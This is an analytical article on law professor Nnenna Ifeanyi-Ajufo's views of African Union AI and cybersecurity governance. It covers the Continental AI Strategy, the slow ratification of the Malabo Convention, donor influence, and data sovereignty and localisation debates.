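# Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo on the African Union's approach to artificial intelligence governance

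## Ifeanyi-Ajufo's role and the African Union's AI policy

Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo is a professor of law and technology at Leeds Beckett University in England. She studies how African states and the African Union (AU), to which all 55 of them belong, govern digital technology. According to her Leeds Beckett staff profile, *Professor Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo*, she took office in the AU's Cyber Security Experts Group on 2 December 2019. She is now its vice-chair, and advises member states and the AU Commission, the AU's permanent secretariat, on cybersecurity law. On 10 November 2025 she became technical adviser to the newer AU Advisory Group on AI and its impact on peace, security and governance (the AI advisory group). She is also an associate fellow at Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs. According to her biography there, *Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo*, she was an AU delegate to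 the United Nations talks on a cybercrime treaty and addressed the UN Security Council on cyberspace in June 2024.

Her view matters because she has seen how AU texts are written. She also advises the institution she criticises, and the British government funds part of her work on African cyber policy. The UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office has given her two grants, in October 2024 for an African framework on peace and security in cyberspace and in October 2025 for an AU scheme to deter cybercrime. In 2026 she also held a fellowship with EU Cyber Direct, the European Union's cyber diplomacy initiative. She has complained about this kind of arrangement herself. In the University of Oxford's interview *Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo*, evidently from the second half of 2023, she spoke of "donor superiority", by which she meant outside states dictating Africa's digital priorities. Her own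 grants do not prove the charge, since an AU department led the first project and consulted member states on it, but a British ministry did pay for the drafting of an AU text, which is relevant to what she writes about foreign dependence.

Her publications include work on internet access as a human right (2013), mobile money in Ghana (2022), the politics of cyber governance in Africa (2023), race and technology design (2023) and Commonwealth cybercrime laws (2024), along with a book on women and cyber rights in Africa that she edited with S. Tladi (2024). Only one title on Leeds Beckett University's list mentions artificial intelligence, a 2024 chapter with W. R. W. Rosli on AI and cyber espionage. No work on the list assesses the AU's Continental AI Strategy of July 2024, so her view of it has to be inferred from her work on the policies that underlie it.

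### How an AU text becomes national law

The AU Commission drafts policy but cannot legislate for member states. A draft normally goes first to experts, then to a specialised technical committee of the ministers responsible for the subject, and then to the Executive Council. Akana and King'ori's *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy* describes the Council as consisting of representatives of the 55 states.

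Ifeanyi-Ajufo's cyberspace framework is going through this process. She was principal investigator for the draft. According to the project's web page, Leeds Beckett University's *An African framework for international peace and security in cyberspace*, the team delivered the draft to the Commission and the British ministry on 31 March 2025, and experts met in Addis Ababa on 17 and 18 November 2025 to review it. The draft still had to go to the technical committees and the Executive Council. The agenda of the Addis Ababa meeting, held a week after she became adviser to the AI advisory group, also included starting work on a common AU position on AI.

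The AI Strategy took five years to go from the first ministerial request to adoption. In 2019 communications ministers meeting in Sharm El Sheikh asked member states to set up a working group on AI, partly to study a common African stance. The group first met in February 2021, chaired by Egypt. In May 2022 it was reported that the AU's development agency and its panel on emerging technologies were preparing a draft, but Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, could not establish whether this was part of the same process. Ministers approved a conceptual framework in November 2023, and the Executive Council then told the Commission to speed up. The Commission held online consultations in April 2024, with technical support from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The Council adopted the strategy three months later.

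The documents the Council adopts can differ greatly in legal force. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, once it enters into force. A policy framework is guidance that a government may follow or ignore. A strategy is a plan. Yilma and Wodajo call such plans "aspirational documents", which set out where governments mean to regulate but do not ordinarily create institutions and need legislation to take effect.

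The European Union also started with a strategy, as Yilma and Wodajo point out. It published a policy paper on AI in April 2018 and a coordinated plan that December, years before its AI Act of 2024. In Africa, legislation has mostly not followed. When they wrote, Yilma and Wodajo could find AI bills only in Morocco and Ethiopia. But the EU can make law that applies in all its member states, whereas an AU strategy affects citizens only if their governments turn it into national policy or law, a step the AU calls domestication.

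Ifeanyi-Ajufo made much the same point about cybersecurity and digital policy, rather than AI, in the University of Oxford interview. She said the AU lacks the EU's regional influence and cannot hold its members to account in digital matters, and that "a mere policy paper doesn't necessarily equate to consensus". Africa's regional economic communities, such as ECOWAS in West Africa and SADC in the south, are a further complication particular to the continent, she said, because they are relatively strong and issue their own cybercrime directives, and the AU has limited influence over them. A government may therefore have to consult two sets of regional texts before it writes any law.

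### What the Continental AI Strategy contains

The Executive Council adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) at its session in Accra, Ghana, on 18 and 19 July 2024. The strategy takes its goals from Agenda 2063, the AU's long-term plan for the continent, and links AI to each of the plan's seven aspirations. Under inclusive growth, it proposes using AI in farming, health, education and public services. Under a peaceful Africa, it addresses disinformation and AI in warfare. Under a strong cultural identity, it calls for systems that respect African languages and heritage.

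The AU strategy puts development first. It ranks agriculture, health and education as the top three sectors for AI, followed closely by climate adaptation. In agriculture, it cites tools already used on a small scale to identify crop diseases and predict produce prices. Other proposed uses include earlier diagnosis of malaria, tuberculosis and cancer, tutoring software and aids for disabled pupils, and warning systems for floods and droughts. According to the strategy, weather and water hazards directly affected more than 110 million Africans in 2022. The proposed measures are modest. In each sector, the AU would designate a centre of excellence, collect examples of what works and help governments share them.

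The Strategy has five focus areas and fifteen actions, which fit together roughly as follows.

| Focus area | Actions, with the Strategy's numbering |
|---|---|
| Benefits | AI in public services (1 of 4, action 2); in priority sectors (3); in private firms (4); support for start-ups (5) |
| Capabilities | Datasets and computing (6); information integrity and media literacy (7); skills (8); research (9) |
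| Risks | Governance and regulation (1); ethical principles (10); technical standards for safety and security (11) |
| Investment | Public and private money for AI (12) |
| Cooperation | Coordination within Africa (13); a part in global AI governance (14); partnerships with other regions (15) |

The count of five comes from the foreword and summary. The body of the document has six because governance has its own heading there.

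The African Union leaves most of the work to member states, which have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for applying its AI policy nationally. They are to write national AI strategies, make AI a national priority, train and keep specialists, find domestic funding and develop regulation. Only six had a stand-alone AI strategy when the Council met: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. The Commission is to write a five-year implementation plan, organise African-led research on the risks, raise funds and hold a yearly conference on AI safety and security. Companies and foreign donors are to invest in or otherwise support African datasets, computing and skills.

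The Commission's list also includes an expert group on AI, peace and security. The AU's Peace and Security Council, the body of member states that makes decisions on conflict, also asked for an advisory group, and Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* treats the two requests as one. Ifeanyi-Ajufo now advises this group, so she is helping to carry out part of the Strategy.

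The Strategy's timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, involves creating governance frameworks and national strategies, raising funds, training staff and setting up an AI advisory board. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start only in 2028. It would be hard to measure whether the first phase is complete by the end of 2026, because the Strategy has no budget, few of its actions have a numerical target or a date, and the index for tracking national progress had yet to be developed.

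Three earlier AU policies lie underneath:

- The Digital Transformation Strategy for 2020 to 2030, the AU's general plan for using digital technology to create growth, jobs and closer integration, supplies the core sectors into which the AI Strategy would bring AI.
- The Data Policy Framework of 2022 gives governments guidance on collecting, protecting and sharing the data from which AI systems learn.
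- The Malabo Convention, a treaty on cybersecurity, electronic transactions and personal data that took nine years to enter into force, offers a binding legal base in the states that have ratified it.

Ifeanyi-Ajufo has judged the Digital Transformation Strategy the most favourably of the three. In the University of Oxford interview she contrasted its people-centred approach, which gives a role to groups outside government, with the security-minded approach of many African governments. She thought it could provide a robust framework if governments carried it out openly, but said it was unclear how that would happen and what it meant for individual countries. She was speaking of general digital policy, before the AI Strategy existed. The AI Strategy at least partly addresses her concern about individual countries, since it acknowledges that states differ widely in electricity, broadband, skills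 and data law, and calls for AU support to differ accordingly. It left the detail to an implementation plan that the Commission had yet to write.

### Why a common policy before the computers

The African Union acknowledges that Africa has little of the infrastructure needed for artificial intelligence. In 2023 the continent had 1.8 per cent of the world's 5,364 large data centres, or fewer than a hundred, and these met about a tenth of African demand. Universities in most African countries lack powerful computers, power cuts are common, and roughly 40 per cent of Africans used the internet in 2023.

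The drafters respond that AI already affects Africa, despite the continent's limited computing capacity. Africans who are online use systems made elsewhere, which often work in English and are trained mostly on other people's data, while a handful of companies hold most of the data on Africans. Imported products can cause all the harms listed in the Strategy, including biased decisions, unlawful surveillance and election disinformation. Scarcity is also a reason to act jointly, because countries that cannot each afford large computers, specialist staff and big datasets might share them. Others are writing the international rules, and most of the forums meet in rich countries. Travel to them is expensive and African delegations are small, so African governments have a better chance of being heard if they agree on a position beforehand.

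The economic argument is the weakest part of the drafters' case. They cite an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could be worth as much as $1.5 trillion to Africa, which they equate with 6 per cent of its GDP. Elsewhere in the document they put that GDP at about $3.4 trillion, which would make $1.5 trillion about 44 per cent. They derive a second figure, $110 billion to $220 billion a year, by assuming that Africa captures 5 per cent of a global estimate by McKinsey for generative AI, but they give no reason for choosing 5 per cent. They concede that evidence on AI's social and economic impact in Africa is lacking.

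Turobov (2025), in *Strategic paradox*, studied 99 AU policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024 and found the same reasoning throughout. He argues that the AU treats a lack of capacity as the reason to act, and uses policy to attract money and build the missing institutions. He admires the ambition but warns that it can exceed what institutions are able to enforce or fund, and he notes that most of the documents are general digital policies or communiqués with no binding force. Because he studied only the AU's documents and statements, his findings can show how the AU argues but not whether its approach works.

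The case looks sound for some of the fifteen actions and weak for others. A parliament can pass a data protection law, set conditions for the AI that ministries buy, or instruct its diplomats without needing a supercomputer. The case looks weak for building African AI systems. The AU wants investment in these to come mainly from African governments and firms, so that the continent has "sovereign AI capabilities", but it calls the private sector's present contribution insignificant and looks to foreign donors and companies for much of the funding.

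Yilma and Wodajo doubt that the Strategy's main purpose was to govern AI in Africa. They cite a speech to the Executive Council in Accra by Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the AU Commission. He told the ministers that the Strategy and a companion text, the African Digital Compact, would "serve as advocacy instruments" in the UN negotiations on a Global Digital Compact. The Council then asked states to promote the Strategy in global discussions on AI governance. Yilma and Wodajo conclude from this that the Strategy can hardly count as a governance instrument. The speech does explain the hurry of 2024, but the same Council decision also asked states to support the Strategy's implementation. The UN adopted its Compact in September 2024, before the first phase of implementation had begun, and a document meant only for that negotiation would not have needed a review in 2027.

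## Whether African Union strategies are carried out

Ifeanyi-Ajufo's main argument is that the AU adopts ambitious texts, but these change little until member states write them into national law and employ people to apply them. Many governments lack the money, skills or equipment to do so, others do not want to, and the AU cannot compel them. She made this argument about cybersecurity and digital policy, mostly in 2023, before the AI Strategy existed.

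In *Cyber governance in Africa*, Ifeanyi-Ajufo (2023) argues that a treaty matters in a country only to the extent that the country has put it into its own laws and strategies. She cited research that only 17 of 54 African countries had a national cybersecurity strategy, and that only three of those strategies met the minimum criteria for an adequate one. Twenty-nine countries had cybersecurity legislation, but she doubted that many could apply it. She wrote that legislators often understand little about the subject and borrow Western statutes that ignore local conditions. In *The current state of cybersecurity in Africa*, an interview for Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme, she recalled that one African country's data protection bill, which she read in 2018, was a word-for-word copy of the UK's Data Protection Act.

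In the interview, Ifeanyi-Ajufo said that wars and political instability make digital policy a lower priority, and that the AU's response was unclear when hackers attacked it in 2023. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies, a research institute of the US defence department, reported similar views from experts at a roundtable it held in May 2024. They blamed poor implementation on a shortage of funds and on presidents and cabinets who did not treat cybersecurity as a priority (Africa Center for Strategic Studies, 2024).

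### The Malabo Convention

The Malabo Convention is her test case, and the best one available, because the AU publishes when each state signed and ratified it. AU heads of state adopted the treaty in June 2014, and it needed 15 ratifications to enter into force. Senegal was the first to ratify, in August 2016. Eight more states followed in 2019 and 2020, and then the pace slowed again. Mauritania deposited the fifteenth ratification on 9 May 2023, and the treaty took effect on 8 June.

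In September 2023, in EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's Cybersecurity Treaty Enters into Force*, Ifeanyi-Ajufo named seven "power countries" that were not among the 15 states that had ratified the treaty: Egypt, Algeria, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Morocco and Ethiopia, where the AU has its seat. She asked whether a treaty without them could regulate cybersecurity for the whole region. The list published by the African Union (2024) on 8 July 2024 shows 16 ratifications, with São Tomé and Príncipe the only addition. Another 13 states, including Nigeria and South Africa, had signed without ratifying. The other 26, including the remaining five of her seven, had done neither.

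Later counts of ratifications differ. At an AU forum in June 2025 the Commission's representative gave the number as 17, though Digital Watch's report of the session, *Open Forum #43 African Union Open Forum Advancing Digital Governance and Transformation* (2025), also gives a range of 14 to 17 and wrongly lists Ghana as not having ratified. Four months later, Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) still gave 16. The Youth Democracy Cohort, which argues for ratification, gives 20 "as of 2026". Even if the highest figure is right, only 36 per cent of member states have joined in twelve years. Kenya may be next, as its Cabinet approved the treaty in 2025, according to Citizen Digital's *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya*, but the National Assembly still had to agree.

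The treaty has not become law across the continent, but the reason is less clear. In the interview, Ifeanyi-Ajufo said the low number of ratifications "demonstrates the lack of capacity to implement an otherwise powerful regulation". The pattern of ratification does not fit that explanation well. Niger, Guinea, Mozambique and Togo have ratified the treaty, while South Africa, Egypt and Morocco, which are much richer, have not. If capacity decided the matter, one would expect the richer countries to be more likely to ratify.

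Her explanation could still hold, because ratification is easy for a government that has no means of applying the treaty and no regulator who would be embarrassed by it, while a government with working agencies and existing statutes has a lot to amend. In that case, the number of ratifications is a poor guide to implementation. Angola ratified in February 2020, but its parliament did not approve a cybersecurity law until 12 August 2026, by 104 votes to 56, according to allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026). Ghana did better, and Ifeanyi-Ajufo uses it as her good example in *Cyber governance in Africa is weak*, her July 2023 piece for The Conversation. She notes that it ratified both the AU treaty and the main European one, passed a law in 2020 and wrote a solid national strategy.

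### An unattractive treaty

Governments may also have stayed out because they had a low opinion of the treaty. It covers electronic transactions, personal data and cybersecurity in one instrument, which no other region has done. Ifeanyi-Ajufo saw this breadth as partly a merit, but she expected combining cybersecurity with data protection to hold the treaty back. She also found most of its definitions less complete than those in the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, which countries outside Europe can join. According to Chatham House, African countries have generally passed separate laws on cybersecurity and data, and they differ on what counts as a cybercrime, what counts as evidence and when police may intercept messages. A government that joins the treaty therefore has to reopen both laws, even if it is content with one of them.

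Many African governments appear to have wanted a treaty, even if not the AU's Malabo Convention. The UN Convention against Cybercrime opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, and 21 African countries had signed by the end of that month. The Malabo Convention took ten years to get that many signatures. The UN treaty may still stall as the Malabo Convention did, since signing is easier than ratifying. Still, an Algerian chaired the committee that drafted the UN treaty and Nigeria has also been prominent in the talks, though neither country has ratified the Malabo Convention. Several African delegations cited the Malabo Convention's inadequacy as a reason to support the UN treaty.

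More African countries have also joined the Budapest Convention. About five had ratified it when Ifeanyi-Ajufo wrote her 2023 article, and Chatham House counted 13 in October 2025. Seychelles had neither signed nor ratified the Malabo Convention as of the AU's 2024 list, but in July 2026 its parliament voted unanimously to join the Budapest Convention, according to Seychelles Nation's *Assembly approves accession to Budapest Convention on Cybercrime*. Ifeanyi-Ajufo regards the two conventions as complementary and would like African states to join both. A busy justice ministry that has to choose may reasonably prefer the Budapest Convention, which gives its police a way to obtain evidence held in Europe and America.

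Some governments have also passed national laws. allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026) reports that President Joseph Boakai signed a Cybercrime Act and a Data Protection Act in August 2026. Liberia was another of the 26 states that had neither signed nor ratified the AU treaty, which is awkward to adopt for countries that cover these subjects in separate laws, as Liberia now does. Cases like this weaken the claim that African governments do not act, but strengthen her other claim that they act separately and that the AU has little influence over the laws they write.

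In allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026), Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu argues that Africa has enough legal frameworks but lacks institutions that can work together under pressure. His evidence is Operation Serengeti 2.0, which INTERPOL ran between June and August 2025 with police from 18 African countries and the UK. They made 1,209 arrests and recovered $97.4 million. He wants regular continental exercises in which police, banks, telephone companies and regulators rehearse their response to a large attack, modelled on an annual exercise organised by NATO's cyber defence centre.

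Skweyiya-Gushu and Ifeanyi-Ajufo agree about capacity but disagree about what should come first. She wrote in 2023 that ratification "could be a panacea" for a divided continent. The police operation counts against that, since INTERPOL could organise it while most of the continent was outside the AU treaty. Law is still necessary, as Skweyiya-Gushu himself says, because investigators need lawful powers and evidence that a court will accept, but a decent national statute may be enough to provide for both.

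### Donors, regional blocs and Smart Africa

She partly attributes the lack of a common approach to foreign aid. Many African countries depend on other states to train their officials, and each donor teaches its own methods. According to a summary of her December 2022 piece on international cooperation, listed by Leeds Beckett University, "divergent cybersecurity visions and models" may derail Africa's cybersecurity without coordination and accountability. In the 2023 article, she asked donors to aim for equal digital capacity instead of training "based on charity".

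Donors can point to Arteaga (2024), who argues in *EU-AU cyber cooperation* that the EU cannot give the AU direct expertise on building a regional system because Africa has no developed cybersecurity structure at the continental level. If so, donors who find no strong partner at the AU will work with individual governments, and the resulting patchwork keeps the AU weak. But some foreign money helps countries work together. The EU and the UN's telecommunications agency support PRIDA, a programme the AU runs to help all its members develop common digital rules. The AU was starting the programme's second phase in 2025.

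The complaint about donors also looks different now that aid has fallen. At the June 2025 forum, the German development agency's director for the AU asked how Africa would pay for its digital plans as international budgets shrank. The AU Commission's representative said African governments and companies would have to contribute more. Participants discussed a levy for development, but too few countries had adopted it. Less foreign money might mean fewer foreign priorities, but African priorities will not replace them unless someone else pays.

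The regional economic communities have their own executives, legislatures and courts, and Ifeanyi-Ajufo wrote in the 2023 article that they owe the AU Commission no explicit or enforceable duty when they set cyber policy. ECOWAS issued its directive on cybercrime in 2011 and SADC its model law in 2012, so many states already had a regional text to work from when the AU adopted the Malabo Convention.

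Smart Africa, a newer rival, is an alliance of African governments, led by Rwanda's president, that works on digital policy largely outside the AU. Ifeanyi-Ajufo told the Global Economic Governance Programme that it was unclear whether to regard it as an intergovernmental body, a civil society organisation or something else. She credited it with involving technology and telephone companies more than any other continental body did. But it had published a continental cybersecurity blueprint while the AU was working on its own strategy, and she asked whether the work would be better done through the AU. Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024) records that African leaders told the Commission in February 2024 to speed up work on the AU strategy. It was still in preparation in June 2025.

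The people who run these programmes are aware of the danger. At the 2025 forum, an audience member warned that the AU Commission, the UN Economic Commission for Africa, Smart Africa and others were each promoting their own version of harmonised policy, which could leave neighbouring countries with incompatible rules. The AU itself may have had the same problem with AI policy, if the draft strategy reported in 2022 was separate from the work of the ministers' working group.

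### Her remedies

One remedy Ifeanyi-Ajufo proposed in the interview was to use the Malabo Convention, once in force, as a platform and amend the parts that did not suit the region. The AU has moved toward doing this. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #8 African Union Open Forum 2024* (2024) lists a revision of the treaty among the initiatives planned that December, and six months later the Commission proposed a committee to find out what was stopping governments and to draft model laws. In both steps, the AU accepts that the text itself is part of the problem. But a planned revision also gives governments that have not yet ratified a reason to wait for the new version.

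She also suggested that "champion" countries lead the others, and named Morocco, Egypt, Ghana and Mauritius. Ghana and Mauritius have ratified the AU treaty, but Morocco and Egypt had not signed it by July 2024. Those two could show their neighbours how to build a cybersecurity agency, but they are poor examples of how to follow an AU text.

Working through the regional blocs seems more promising in the short term, and Ifeanyi-Ajufo called it a viable complement to the AU. ECOWAS has a court that can rule against member states. In 2020, the court found that part of Nigeria's Cybercrime Act violated freedom of expression. The AU has nothing comparable for its digital policies. But she acknowledged that ECOWAS members also depart from the bloc's rules, and regional directives still depend on governments being willing to apply them.

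Public declarations have had less effect. At a 2022 summit in Lomé, Togo, more than 27 African countries, by Ifeanyi-Ajufo's account, issued a declaration promising to promote cybersecurity and endorsing the Malabo Convention. Only four states ratified the convention between the start of that year and July 2024. This is why her call for open and accountable implementation matters. At the 2025 forum, an organiser of the African School on Internet Governance said of the recommendations that African meetings produce every year, "we don't go back to them and see if we are actually implementing". For the UN cybercrime treaty, Chatham House proposes that the AU arrange peer review of national laws and set up a continental mechanism to track ratification and implementation. This would cost much less than her other remedy, which is for the AU to spend more of its own money on training and digital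 governance.

### Strategies as a way to build capacity

Two studies of AU policy give reasons to judge it by other standards. Turobov argues that the AU writes policy to attract money and build institutions. If so, a strategy should be judged by whether states can carry it out years later, rather than on the day they adopt it.

The Digital Transformation Strategy was halfway through its ten years in 2025, old enough to assess. That year, the UN Economic Commission for Africa's chief digital officer told the 2025 forum that the share of Africans online had risen from 37 to 38 per cent in a year, which he called unacceptable. He blamed prices, poor infrastructure, low digital literacy and fragmented policy. Other things also affect that number, and connectivity might have grown even more slowly without the strategy. But the strategy has not so far brought the rapid growth in capacity that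 would justify writing a plan before building capacity.

Yilma and Wodajo conclude that the AU meant the AI Strategy largely for use in UN negotiations. If so, the strategy has not necessarily failed if few countries pass laws to carry it out. Cyber policy offers some evidence that African states can make diplomatic gains without national laws. In February 2024, AU leaders agreed a common position on how international law applies in cyberspace, which Chatham House called a significant development. No parliament had to pass a law for this. In the UN cybercrime talks, African states also obtained a treaty that stresses technical help for poorer countries.

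The AU deserves only part of the credit for that second success. Ifeanyi-Ajufo noted that it was an observer in those talks, and that the African Group formed there did not represent an AU position. Algeria, Nigeria and Egypt held senior posts in the negotiations, but none had joined the AU's own treaty. Their governments had influence because of their diplomats and their countries' importance. A continental text may help smaller delegations more, since they cannot prepare a position on every clause, but there is not enough evidence from cyber governance to tell whether it does.

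### What the record implies for AI

States do not have to sign or ratify the AI Strategy, so it cannot fail in the way the Malabo Convention has. This also means its failure would be harder to see. Anyone can count the parties to the Convention on the AU's list, but the AU adopted the Strategy before it had an index to track national progress.

Counting national AI strategies can be a misleading way to judge whether countries are carrying out the AU's AI strategy. Six countries already had national strategies in July 2024, before the AU's existed, so they could not have adopted them in response to it. The AU's treaty list also doesn't suggest that those six countries, or the two with AI bills, are especially committed to AU instruments.

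| State | National AI policy | Malabo Convention, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Strategy by July 2024 | Neither signed nor ratified |
| Benin | Strategy by July 2024 | Signed in 2015, not ratified |
| Egypt | Strategy by July 2024 | Neither signed nor ratified |
| Ethiopia | Bill by 2025 | Neither signed nor ratified |
| Mauritius | Strategy by July 2024 | Ratified in 2018 |
| Morocco | Bill by 2025 | Neither signed nor ratified |
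| Rwanda | Strategy by July 2024 | Ratified in 2019 |
| Senegal | Strategy by July 2024 | Ratified in 2016 |

Three of the eight countries had ratified the treaty that was supposed to give the AI Strategy a binding basis in data protection and cybersecurity, compared with 16 of the AU's 55 member states. Eight countries are too few for the difference to be meaningful. The two countries drafting AI laws had not signed the treaty. A national strategy can easily quote the AU in its preface and owe the rest of its content to a consultant or donor, so crediting the AU with later strategies would require evidence that governments used its text, advisers or money.

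Some evidence suggests that her argument about cybersecurity also applies to the data policies underneath the AI Strategy. In a dissertation that Leeds Beckett University dates to April 2026, A. Odubela examined African rules on moving data across borders. Odubela found persistent gaps between ambition and practice in the Malabo Convention, the AU Data Policy Framework and the digital rules of the African free trade area, with low ratification or weak means of implementation, and limited institutional support. The university lists Ifeanyi-Ajufo as an editor of the dissertation, so it is not fully independent confirmation of her argument. In March 2026 she also co-hosted an episode of Chatham House's *Africa Aware* (2026) on Africa's digital future. Chatham House's introduction to the episode gives fragmented regulation as one reason for uneven growth, along with expensive broadband and unreliable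 power, but the wording is the institute's, not hers.

Her argument applies most directly to the parts of the AI Strategy that need a government to legislate, hire or spend. It applies less to the common position on AI that AU experts began work on in November 2025, because leaders can adopt a position without doing any of these. The AU agreed on another common position in February 2024. The national AI regulators, public datasets and trained specialists that the Strategy calls for are closer to what the Malabo Convention required, and the AU has no more power to obtain them than it had in 2014.

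## Data sovereignty, foreign dependence and ethics

Ifeanyi-Ajufo wants African countries to have data sovereignty, meaning that they decide how others hold, use and profit from their data. One way to pursue this is data localisation, which requires data to stay in the country they come from, but she doubts that countries can achieve sovereignty by keeping all their data at home. She gave this view in the 2023 interview with the Global Economic Governance Programme, where she was discussing data centres and digital policy, not AI. The question matters more for AI, because AI systems learn from data and need data centres to run.

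### Who benefits from new data centres

An interviewer cited an estimate that Africa would gain about 700 data centres in the coming decade. Ifeanyi-Ajufo called the boom a phase of "data capitalism" that reflects the continent's digital dependence. She said that international companies want the African market and that the interest in building the centres does not necessarily come from the AU or Africans. She asked whether the centres would build capacity within Africa or serve outsiders, which "could be termed 'data colonialism'".

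As examples, she said that African leaders may readily hand comprehensive national data to companies such as Google, which may in turn fund data centres, and that foreign companies often manage election systems and keep the data outside Africa. She named no country or contract in either case, so the examples explain her worry but do not show how common these practices are. Some governments seem to have become warier since then. *Africa's Digital Edge* (Bômont and Marangio, 2026) reports that Ghana, Zambia and Zimbabwe declined health deals with the United States because of concerns about data. Three refusals are too few to establish a trend, but they count against the idea that African leaders do not consider the consequences of sharing data.

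The word "colonialism" is also disputed. In *Beyond Digital Colonialism*, Ajibona separates the theory that turning life into data is itself colonial from the claim that Western technological dominance continues colonial rule. Ajibona considers the second claim imprecise and counterproductive for AI governance. Ifeanyi-Ajufo's usage is closer to that claim, although she applies it to outsiders in general and questions Chinese motives as readily as American ones. Her practical point does not depend on the label, because one can still ask who owns a data centre, whom it employs, who may use its computers and where the profits go.

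She also doubted that African governments could regulate the new centres, because many had weak or copied data protection laws. The African Union noted in its AI Strategy that the number of African countries with a data protection law had more than doubled in a decade, though this is weak evidence that the laws are enforced.

### Senegal and the AU headquarters

Senegal has gone further than most African countries in moving government data back into the country. The South China Morning Post's *African nations continue to put trust in Huawei for data management* reports that President Macky Sall opened a data centre in June 2021, built with Huawei's technical support and money from the Export-Import Bank of China. He said it would strengthen the country's digital sovereignty and called for the rapid transfer of data held abroad. Georgetown University describes Senegal as the first African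 country to copy China's model of requiring all servers to be inside the country. Georgetown puts the cost at $18.2 million, AidData at $83.3 million and the newspaper at $150 million, though these figures may not all cover the same work.

Ifeanyi-Ajufo called Senegal's ambition commendable but questioned whether it was feasible across Africa. The technology companies and most of the infrastructure are foreign, and cybersecurity requires some cooperation with other states, so outside powers may still be able to access data stored within a country. As a warning, she cited reports that servers in the AU's Chinese-built headquarters had been secretly sending data to China.

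She dated that incident to 2019, but *African Union headquarters hack (2018)*, by De Tomas Colatin, records that the French newspaper Le Monde published the report on 26 January 2018. Citing anonymous AU sources, Le Monde reported that computers in the AU headquarters had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. The AU reportedly discovered this about a year before the article appeared and replaced its servers. A later search reportedly found microphones in desks and walls. According to the South China Morning Post, China paid for the $200 million building, which opened in 2012.

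Chinese and AU officials denied the story. China's foreign ministry called it "groundless accusations", CNN (2018) reported. The head of the AU Commission, Moussa Faki Mahamat, said in Beijing, with China's foreign minister beside him, that the AU had no secret files and nothing to spy on, according to Africanews (2018). An organisation that depends on a donor has reason to avoid a public quarrel with it, so his denial is weak evidence that the story was false. But the accusation came from unnamed sources and remains an allegation.

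If the report is true, it supports Ifeanyi-Ajufo's argument more strongly than she made clear. The servers were already in the AU's own building in Addis Ababa, so storing the data locally had not protected it. Moving servers to Senegal changes which courts and police have power over them, but the country still relies on a foreign company for equipment and technical support. None of this shows that anyone has taken data from the Senegalese centre.

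She recommended starting with sensitive government data, particularly electoral data, and building the skills needed to look after them. *Digital Sovereignty in Africa* (2024), a policy brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, recommends much the same and warns against equating localisation with sovereignty. CIGI also supported the series in which her interview appeared, so the brief is not independent confirmation.

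### Whose sovereignty?

Keeping electoral data in the country protects them from a foreign company or state, but not from the sitting government, which may have the most to gain from misusing them. Ifeanyi-Ajufo did not raise this problem in her answer about localisation, but she had written about a similar one earlier.

In EU Cyber Direct's *Net Politics in Africa* (January 2022), she warned against "net nationalism", by which she meant a nationalist agenda applied to the internet. Governments that follow it try to run the internet through "independent and often indiscriminate national laws" and expect citizens to behave online as the government wants. Her main example was Nigeria, which banned Twitter in June 2021 after the company removed a post by the president. The government also wanted Twitter to register locally. This can be reasonable, since it gives courts and tax offices someone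 to deal with, but officials demanded it while threatening to prosecute Nigerians who used the site.

She was writing about cybersecurity and did not discuss data storage or AI. But she feared net nationalism would obstruct legal assistance between countries and the flow of information across borders, and strict data localisation can obstruct both. She favoured cooperation instead, because many African institutions lack the skills and money to secure their networks alone. Together, the article and the later interview suggest a distinction between a government's power over data and a country's ability to use them. A localisation law can increase the government's power without training the engineers needed to use the data.

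### The case for stricter localisation

Supporters of localisation could reply that Ifeanyi-Ajufo has the order wrong. African countries that wait for their own suppliers before requiring local storage may wait forever, whereas a legal requirement creates customers for local data centres. Motolani Peltola, a lecturer at Tampere University in Finland, makes much of this case in the Global Economic Governance Programme's *The pursuit of digital sovereignty and local data ownership*. Local storage lets a government protect data centres as strategic assets, and running them develops expertise in data services and cybersecurity. Nigeria has justified its rules partly as a way to reduce its trade deficit in technology. China used strict localisation to help its own companies grow at the expense of foreign competitors.

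The Chinese precedent offers limited encouragement because most African countries lack the vast domestic market that China had and the companies able to supply it. Peltola acknowledges that localisation can raise prices, restrict trade and leave the security problem unsolved if foreign firms provide all the equipment and expertise. She also notes an association between localisation and declining internet freedom. One may not cause the other, since a government that wants to censor the internet may also want data kept within its borders.

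*Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (Jani, 2026) reports research from Kenya, where the pursuit of digital sovereignty has in some cases deepened dependence. Senegal faces the same risk, because a project meant to reduce its reliance on foreigners came with a foreign loan and a foreign builder. Whether that was a bad deal depends on the alternatives. A state that would otherwise rent data storage abroad is dependent either way, and may prefer to at least have the building.

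### Sharing African infrastructure

Data localisation can apply to the whole continent rather than to each country. In *Towards an African Narrative on Digital Sovereignty* (2022), the Berlin research institute HIIG writes, "Data about people in Africa should remain in Africa". Under that rule, a small country could use a neighbour's data centre instead of building its own for every purpose.

Sharing data infrastructure is attractive because data centres are unevenly distributed. Khusoko (2026) counted 56 in South Africa, 19 in Kenya and 17 in Nigeria in mid-2025, numbers that many other countries would struggle to match. Sharing would divide the cost and give researchers more data to work with, which matters for languages spoken in several countries.

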